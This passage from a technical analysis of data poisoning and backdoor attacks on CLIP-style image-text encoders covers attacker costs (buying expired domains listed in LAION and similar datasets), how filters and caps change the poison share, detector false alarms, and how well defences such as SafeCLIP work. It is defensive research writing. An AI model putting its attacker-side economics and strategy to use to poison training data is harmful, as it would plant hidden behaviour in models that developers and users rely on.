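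Filtering can also raise the poison share. Suppose a filter reduces 100 billion pairs to 5 billion, and 300 clean-label poisoned pairs all pass it. Their share of the dataset is now 20 times as large. This makes no difference if the attack needs a constant number of poisoned pairs. Under full dilution, where success depends on the share, the attacker needs only one-twentieth as many poisoned pairs as without the filter.

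A filter also protects only the images it has checked. LAION's creators used CLIP to filter their data before they published the list of image addresses, but Carlini and colleagues' simulated attacker changed the images afterwards. Their test therefore did not measure how well the filter would have caught the false pairs. Ordinary changes are also common. The researchers found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, nine months after its release. They checked a few thousand of the affected web domains and found no sign of a deliberate attack. A developer who wants the filter's protection has to run it again on the downloaded images.

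**Per-concept caps** limit how many pairs about a common subject enter the training set. MetaCLIP's method, which Chuang and colleagues extend to other languages, takes about 500,000 concepts from WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Wikipedia and counts how many captions in the raw data contain each one. If the count exceeds a threshold t, the method keeps each matching pair with probability t divided by the count. Otherwise, it keeps all of them.

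For example, suppose 1.7 million captions mention bananas, the threshold is 170,000 and, for simplicity, these captions match no other concept. Each pair then has a 10% chance of entering the training set, so an attacker who needs 300 poisoned pairs there has to publish about 3,000. If the raw data grow tenfold and the threshold stays the same, the attacker has to publish about 30,000. The number to publish can therefore grow in proportion to the raw data even if poisoning the encoder always takes 300 pairs in the training set.

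The cap removes poisoned and clean banana pairs at the same rate, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. It does limit the number of clean pairs that a whole-class attack has to outweigh, but developers raise the cap as their datasets grow. The cap was 20,000 for CLIP's 400 million pairs and 170,000 for MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion. It rose 8.5-fold while the dataset grew about sixfold, so the number of clean pairs for a common concept grew at least as fast as the data.

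Caps don't offer this protection for rare concepts, because every pair about them stays in. Mishra and colleagues also repeat pairs about rare concepts, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7% in one test. Training would then use a poisoned pair about a rare subject more times than the average number of passes. They also split each caption into sentences and pair the image with each sentence separately, so one social media post can become several training pairs, and the poison count P can exceed the number of posts an attacker makes.

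### Does a larger dataset make poison easier to detect?

General filters aim to improve data quality, but some methods look for poison directly. Huang and colleagues train an encoder on the suspect data, then search random batches for images whose vectors lie unusually far from their neighbours in the same batch. When poison is rare, a batch seldom contains more than a few poisoned images, so each one's nearest neighbours are mostly clean and relatively distant.

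Huang and colleagues removed the most unusual-looking 10% of a poisoned CC3M dataset and trained a new encoder on the rest. Most of their backdoors then succeeded less than 1% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Their explanation suggests that a larger dataset with the same number of poisoned images should be at least as easy to clean, because those images would be even more isolated in each batch. But the method also needs an encoder that has learned to respond distinctively to the trigger. If a larger dataset weakens the backdoor, it may also weaken the signal the detector uses.

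*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) tests a defense that divides the training data into safe and risky pairs and trains on the two groups differently. The share of poison left among the supposedly safe pairs fell markedly as the dataset grew from 100,000 to a million pairs. Larger datasets may therefore help the defender directly, as well as by diluting the poison. But a million pairs is 10,000 times fewer than SigLIP 2 uses, and even a very small error rate could leave a few hundred poisoned pairs among billions.

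### What do accidental repeats and rare concepts show?

Web data contain patterns that resemble poison even when nobody planted them. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical birthday cake pictures in CC3M by ranking images with their outlier detector and checking the top of the list by hand. These pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than twice the count and three times the share of Carlini and Terzis's 300 poisoned pairs.

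These pictures show that hundreds of copies of one image and caption can get through the preparation of a widely used dataset. A similarity filter would probably keep them, because the caption does describe a cake, but deduplication would remove them.

The cake pictures are weaker evidence about deliberate backdoors. An attacker's pairs show different scenes that share a patch, so the encoder has to learn that the patch alone predicts the caption. The cake pictures are nearly identical, so the encoder could learn them as ordinary pictures of a cake. Small patterns made two encoders match other images to the cake caption, but that doesn't settle whether the encoders learned something like a backdoor, because Huang and colleagues don't report running the same search for a caption that appears only once. The patterns also don't test dilution, since the number of cake pictures in the larger dataset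 is unknown.

The outlier ranking also turned up many copies of a placeholder image that reads "this image is no longer available", each with the caption of the picture it replaced. As in targeted poisoning, one image has many false captions. But these captions describe unrelated things, so they pull the image's vector in many directions, whereas poisoned captions all pull it towards the same class.

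Google's 100-billion-pair study provides evidence about clean rare concepts. On a test of identifying where in the world a photo of a household item comes from, an encoder scored 35.9% after ten passes through 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after one pass through 100 billion. Both encoders saw the same number of examples, and because the smaller dataset was a random sample of the larger, each concept had about the same share and total exposures in both. The larger dataset contained ten times as many distinct examples of each concept, each seen once instead of ten times.

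An encoder can learn uncommon associations without seeing any pair twice, and it seems to learn more from distinct examples than from repeats, as it did in *Octen-WebGR*. A single pass through a very large dataset wouldn't by itself prevent poisoning.

The study can't show what happens to a fixed number of pairs as the dataset grows, because the number of examples of each concept grew too. Its rare concepts are also much more common than poison would be. Maori, the rarest language it lists, makes up about 0.001% of the data, or around a million pairs in 100 billion. Three hundred poisoned pairs among those 100 billion would be more than 3,000 times rarer.

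## How do larger datasets change the costs of attack and defence?

Larger datasets make defence more expensive, because a developer who wants to remove 300 poisoned pairs from billions has to search the whole dataset. Whether larger datasets also make attacks more expensive depends on the scaling exponent γ. At the prices researchers published in 2023, many attackers could have afforded to poison a public dataset even under full dilution.

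### What would it have cost to control 0.01% of a dataset?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for a year by spending $60 to register expired domains that appear in its public list of image addresses. They counted the images on domains that were for sale in August 2022 and used prices from July 2023.

LAION-400M has about 408 million pairs, so 0.01% of it is about 40,000 pairs, at 0.15 cents each. Other papers sometimes give a different price; Huang and colleagues, for example, cite this work for a figure of $10. At 0.15 cents each, 300 pairs would cost 45 cents, but an attacker has to buy a whole domain, so the minimum cost is the price of one registration. If that domain hosts enough images, an attack that needs 75 pairs costs as much as one that needs 300.

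Carlini and colleagues also report the share of each dataset that $1,000 would have bought. These shares are minimums, so the prices per image below are maximums.

| Dataset | Pairs | Released | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 | 38 cents |
| CC12M | 12 million | 2021 | 0.12% | 14,000 | 7 cents |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
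| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.13 cents |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.4 cents |

Poisoning an image in LAION-400M cost nearly 80 times less than poisoning one in CC3M, probably because larger datasets contain more images from each domain. If the number of poisoned images an attack needs, P*, stays constant as datasets grow, attacking a larger dataset is therefore no more expensive and may be cheaper.

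Under full dilution, the attacker must poison the same share of a dataset whatever its size, and the price of a given share didn't clearly rise with size. LAION-2B-en is 700 times as large as CC3M, but the share of it that $1,000 bought was only eight times smaller. Age could explain some of that difference, because more of the domains in an older dataset have expired. But COYO-700M is both larger and newer than LAION-400M, and on the day it came out, $1,000 bought twice as large a share of it.

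Suppose an attack takes 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, and an attacker could control pairs in a published list of 10 billion for 0.15 cents each. If the attacker had to poison the same fraction of the larger dataset, the attack would take a million pairs and cost $1,500. If the number needed grew with the square root of dataset size, it would take about 17,300 pairs and cost $26. If 300 pairs were still enough, the attacker might need only one domain registration.

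Useful pairs probably cost more than this, because their captions must already mention the target class. When Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning by training on LAION-400M, they limited themselves to $1,000 for the 10,000 pairs in their ten attacks on class labels, or up to 10 cents per pair. They also chose classes with at least 1,000 suitable captions on cheap domains, and a rare class might not have that many. At 10 cents per pair, a million pairs would cost $100,000.

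The attack also reaches only people who download the images after the purchase. LAION-400M had at least 10 downloads a month and CC3M at least 29. People rarely downloaded the lists of billions of images in full and usually used smaller selections from them. These prices don't apply to private datasets such as Google's WebLI, because an outsider can't look up which domains they use.

### Can developers check that the images haven't changed?

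A dataset's maintainers can block this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

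The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks.

Strict checking discards many harmless images. In 2023, 2.9 million of CC3M's original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes their hashes. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

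Hashes prevent later substitutions whatever the value of γ, but they can't detect poison that was already online when the maintainers made the list. Strict checking could help that earlier attacker. If the poisoned images still match their hashes while two-thirds of the clean ones don't, discarding the mismatches triples the poison share, so under full dilution the attacker would need only a third as many pairs.

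### How many pairs must an attacker publish?

An attacker who can't change the images in an existing dataset has to publish new pairs and hope that a crawler collects them. Let W be the number of image-text pairs on the web, and s the fraction of them that reaches the dataset. If clean and poisoned pairs are equally likely to get in, the dataset has N = sW pairs, and the attacker must publish P*/s. Writing the required count as P* = kN^γ, where k depends on the attack and the training method, gives

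$$\text{pairs to publish}=\frac{P^{*}}{s}=k\,s^{\gamma-1}\,W^{\gamma}$$

If the required count is constant (γ = 0), this is k/s. A developer who collects more of the web then makes the attack easier, because each poisoned pair is more likely to enter the dataset.

Under full dilution (γ = 1), s cancels out and the attacker must publish kW pairs, where k is now the required share. Collecting ten times as much of the same web brings in ten times as many pairs, both clean and poisoned, so the attacker has to publish more only if the web itself grows.

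The table shows some examples, again starting from 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million. The sizes of the web are invented.

| Pairs on the web | Fraction collected | Dataset | To publish, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1 billion | 300,000 | 5.5 million | 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 10 billion | 30,000 | 1.7 million | 100 million |
| 10 trillion | 0.1% | 10 billion | 300,000 | 17 million | 1 billion |

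The datasets in the last two rows are the same size, but the attacker has to publish ten times as many pairs in the last row, whatever the value of γ. Dataset size alone therefore doesn't determine how many pairs an attacker has to publish. Collecting more of the same web makes an attack harder only if γ is above 1.

The formula also shows why public lists attract attackers. Every pair on the list is already in the dataset, so someone who takes over listed images needs only P* pairs. If developers check hashes, the attacker has to publish new pairs instead, and if each has a 1% chance of getting into the dataset, the attacker needs 100 times as many.

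Developers also filter the data they collect, and a filter may keep different fractions of the clean and poisoned pairs. If it keeps a fraction c of the clean pairs and a fraction q of the poisoned ones, the attacker must publish c^γ/q times as many poisoned pairs as without the filter.

| Clean pairs kept | Poisoned pairs kept | Pairs to publish, γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 times as many | no change |
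| 10% | 1% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 1% | 100 times | 90 times |
| 5% | 50% | 2 times | a tenth as many |

With a constant count, only the fraction of poisoned pairs that pass the filter matters, so even deleting pairs at random would help. Under full dilution, the filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the poisoned pairs than of the clean ones. The last row could describe a similarity filter that lets through clean-label poisoned pairs more often than ordinary web pairs.

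### How many clean pairs would a detector flag?

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10 million of a billion clean pairs. Checking those by hand at five seconds per pair would take almost 14,000 hours. If the detector also caught 95% of 300 poisoned pairs, only about one flagged pair in 35,000 would be poisoned. With the same 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, about one flagged pair in 100 would be poisoned.

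But a developer who only wants a safe encoder can delete everything the detector flags and lose 1% of the clean data. The poisoned pairs that the detector misses matter more than this loss. If it misses 5% of the poison, 15 of the 300 poisoned pairs would remain, so the attacker would have to plant 20 times as many to keep 300 in the dataset. The factor is about 20 for any plausible γ, because deleting 1% of the clean pairs barely changes the size of the dataset.

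False alarms matter more to someone who wants to know whether an attack took place. If a successful attack needs the same number of poisoned pairs at any dataset size, each tenfold increase in the dataset means ten times as many false alarms per poisoned pair. Under full dilution, the number of poisoned pairs needed grows in proportion to the dataset, so the ratio stays the same.

Huang and colleagues' detector looks for images whose vectors are unusually isolated. Its false-alarm rate was below 1% on some attacks and much higher on others. The table gives the results for one version of the detector, set to catch 95% of the poison in each case, on their 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M. The last column assumes that the false-alarm rate would be the same in a larger dataset.

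| Attack | False alarms with ResNet-50 | False alarms with ViT-B/16 | Clean pairs flagged per billion (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning of one photo | 0.06% | 5.7% | 0.6 million |
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.9% | 2.5 million |
| Colour filter | 0.27% | 12.8% | 2.7 million |
| Patch, clean-label | 11.2% | 79.1% | 112 million |

The detector worked much better with a ResNet-50, which a developer could use to clean the data before training a different encoder. Clean-label poisoning was hard to detect with either encoder.

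In practice, developers can't set the detector to catch exactly 95% of the poison, because they don't know which pairs are poisoned. Huang and colleagues instead deleted a fixed percentage of the most suspicious pairs and retrained the encoder. Deleting 1% stopped the ordinary patch trigger. After they deleted 10%, the colour filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and an attack with three triggers and several target classes worked 15% of the time. Adding a self-supervised loss during retraining cut both success rates to below 0.5%.

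Running the detector on CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. The detector compares each image only with a random batch, so the time should grow in proportion to the dataset's size, reaching about 4,300 GPU-hours for 10 billion pairs. These figures exclude training the encoder that the detector needs, which took about 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 400 on the larger CC12M.

Against the patch trigger, the detector worked almost as well on CC12M as on CC3M. It ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% on CC3M. For clean-label poisoning, the figure fell from 97.1% to 89.7%. But Huang and colleagues kept the poison share constant, so the larger dataset also contained more poisoned pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work if the number of poisoned pairs stayed at 300 while the dataset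 grew.

### How well do defences during and after training work?

Other defences are designed to stop the encoder from learning the false association or to remove it afterwards. Their developers tested them on poisoned datasets of up to about 3 million pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested their method, RoCLIP, on a million pairs from CC3M. In every third epoch, RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption from a changing pool instead of its own caption. In their main test, targeted poisoning succeeded on 2 of 16 photos with RoCLIP, down from 15 without it. RoCLIP also stopped the backdoor entirely.

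SafeCLIP, the defence in *Better Safe than Sorry*, first trains on images and captions separately, then matches them only for pairs that look safe. On CC3M, it reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to zero and that of four backdoor attacks to 0.3% or less. Before filtering, 0.05% of pairs were poisoned. Among the pairs that looked safe, the poisoned share fell as the dataset grew from 100,000 pairs to 1 million, where it was 0.0004%, but it was no lower at 3 million, where it was 0.0006%.

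CleanCLIP works after training. Bansal and colleagues tested it on encoders that they had trained on up to 3 million pairs.

Other researchers' tests were less favourable to these defences. When Huang and colleagues poisoned a single photo, the attack succeeded against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. This result covers only one photo, but the poison share was 0.01%, a fifth of the share in SafeCLIP's own main test. The faint overlay also worked 53.6% of the time against SafeCLIP.

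Yao and colleagues tested all three defences against ToxicTextCLIP, their method for writing more effective poisoned captions, again using a million pairs each from CC3M and YFCC. For targeted poisoning, the table shows the percentage of 24 photos that the encoder misclassified. For text triggers, it shows how often the attacker's chosen images came first in search results.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
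|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, targeted poisoning | 95.8% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| CC3M, word trigger | 92.7% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 29.7% |
| CC3M, sentence trigger | 98.7% | 91.2% | 86.6% | 61.0% |
| YFCC, targeted poisoning | 91.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 54.2% |
| YFCC, word trigger | 70.6% | 25.9% | 58.2% | 23.5% |
| YFCC, sentence trigger | 79.1% | 72.7% | 56.5% | 41.5% |

SafeCLIP did best in every row, but most of the targeted attacks still worked against it. (A single test of 24 photos can't give 64.2%, so that figure may be an average or a misprint.) Simpler poisoned captions, without ToxicTextCLIP's improvements, fooled encoders defended by SafeCLIP on 25% of the CC3M photos. These encoders trained for 10 epochs, compared with 48 in SafeCLIP's own tests, which may have put the defence at a disadvantage.

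Web-scale training often makes only a few passes over the data, which could be a problem for these defences. SafeCLIP starts with six extra passes, which its developers report add about 30% to total training time. For an encoder trained for only four passes over 10 billion pairs, six more would add 150%. Two might be enough, since one pass of separate training on images and captions already removes most of the poison, though that would still add about 50%. RoCLIP would need a different schedule for single-pass training, because it changes how it matches images and captions from one epoch to the next.

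### Which defence costs depend on γ?

The value of γ doesn't change the cost of these extra passes or of running a detector over the whole dataset. But it affects whether a developer can save money by working with a small random sample.

CleanCLIP needs about 100,000 clean pairs. Suppose a developer draws them at random from a dataset of 10 billion pairs that an attacker has successfully poisoned. If the attack took only 300 poisoned pairs, the sample would have a 99.7% chance of containing none of them. Under full dilution, the attack would have taken about a million poisoned pairs, and the sample would contain about ten. Verma and colleagues found that five poisoned pairs were enough to keep a backdoor partly working, so the developer would need a cleaner source.

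The sample is more useful to the detector under full dilution. A developer could train an encoder on 1% of the data and use it to score all 10 billion pairs. The sample would have the same poison share as the full dataset, so the encoder should learn the backdoor and respond to the trigger. With a constant count of 300, the sample would contain about three poisoned pairs. An encoder trained on it probably wouldn't learn the backdoor, and the detector could miss the other 297 pairs. The developer would then have to train the detector's encoder on much more of the data, perhaps all of it.
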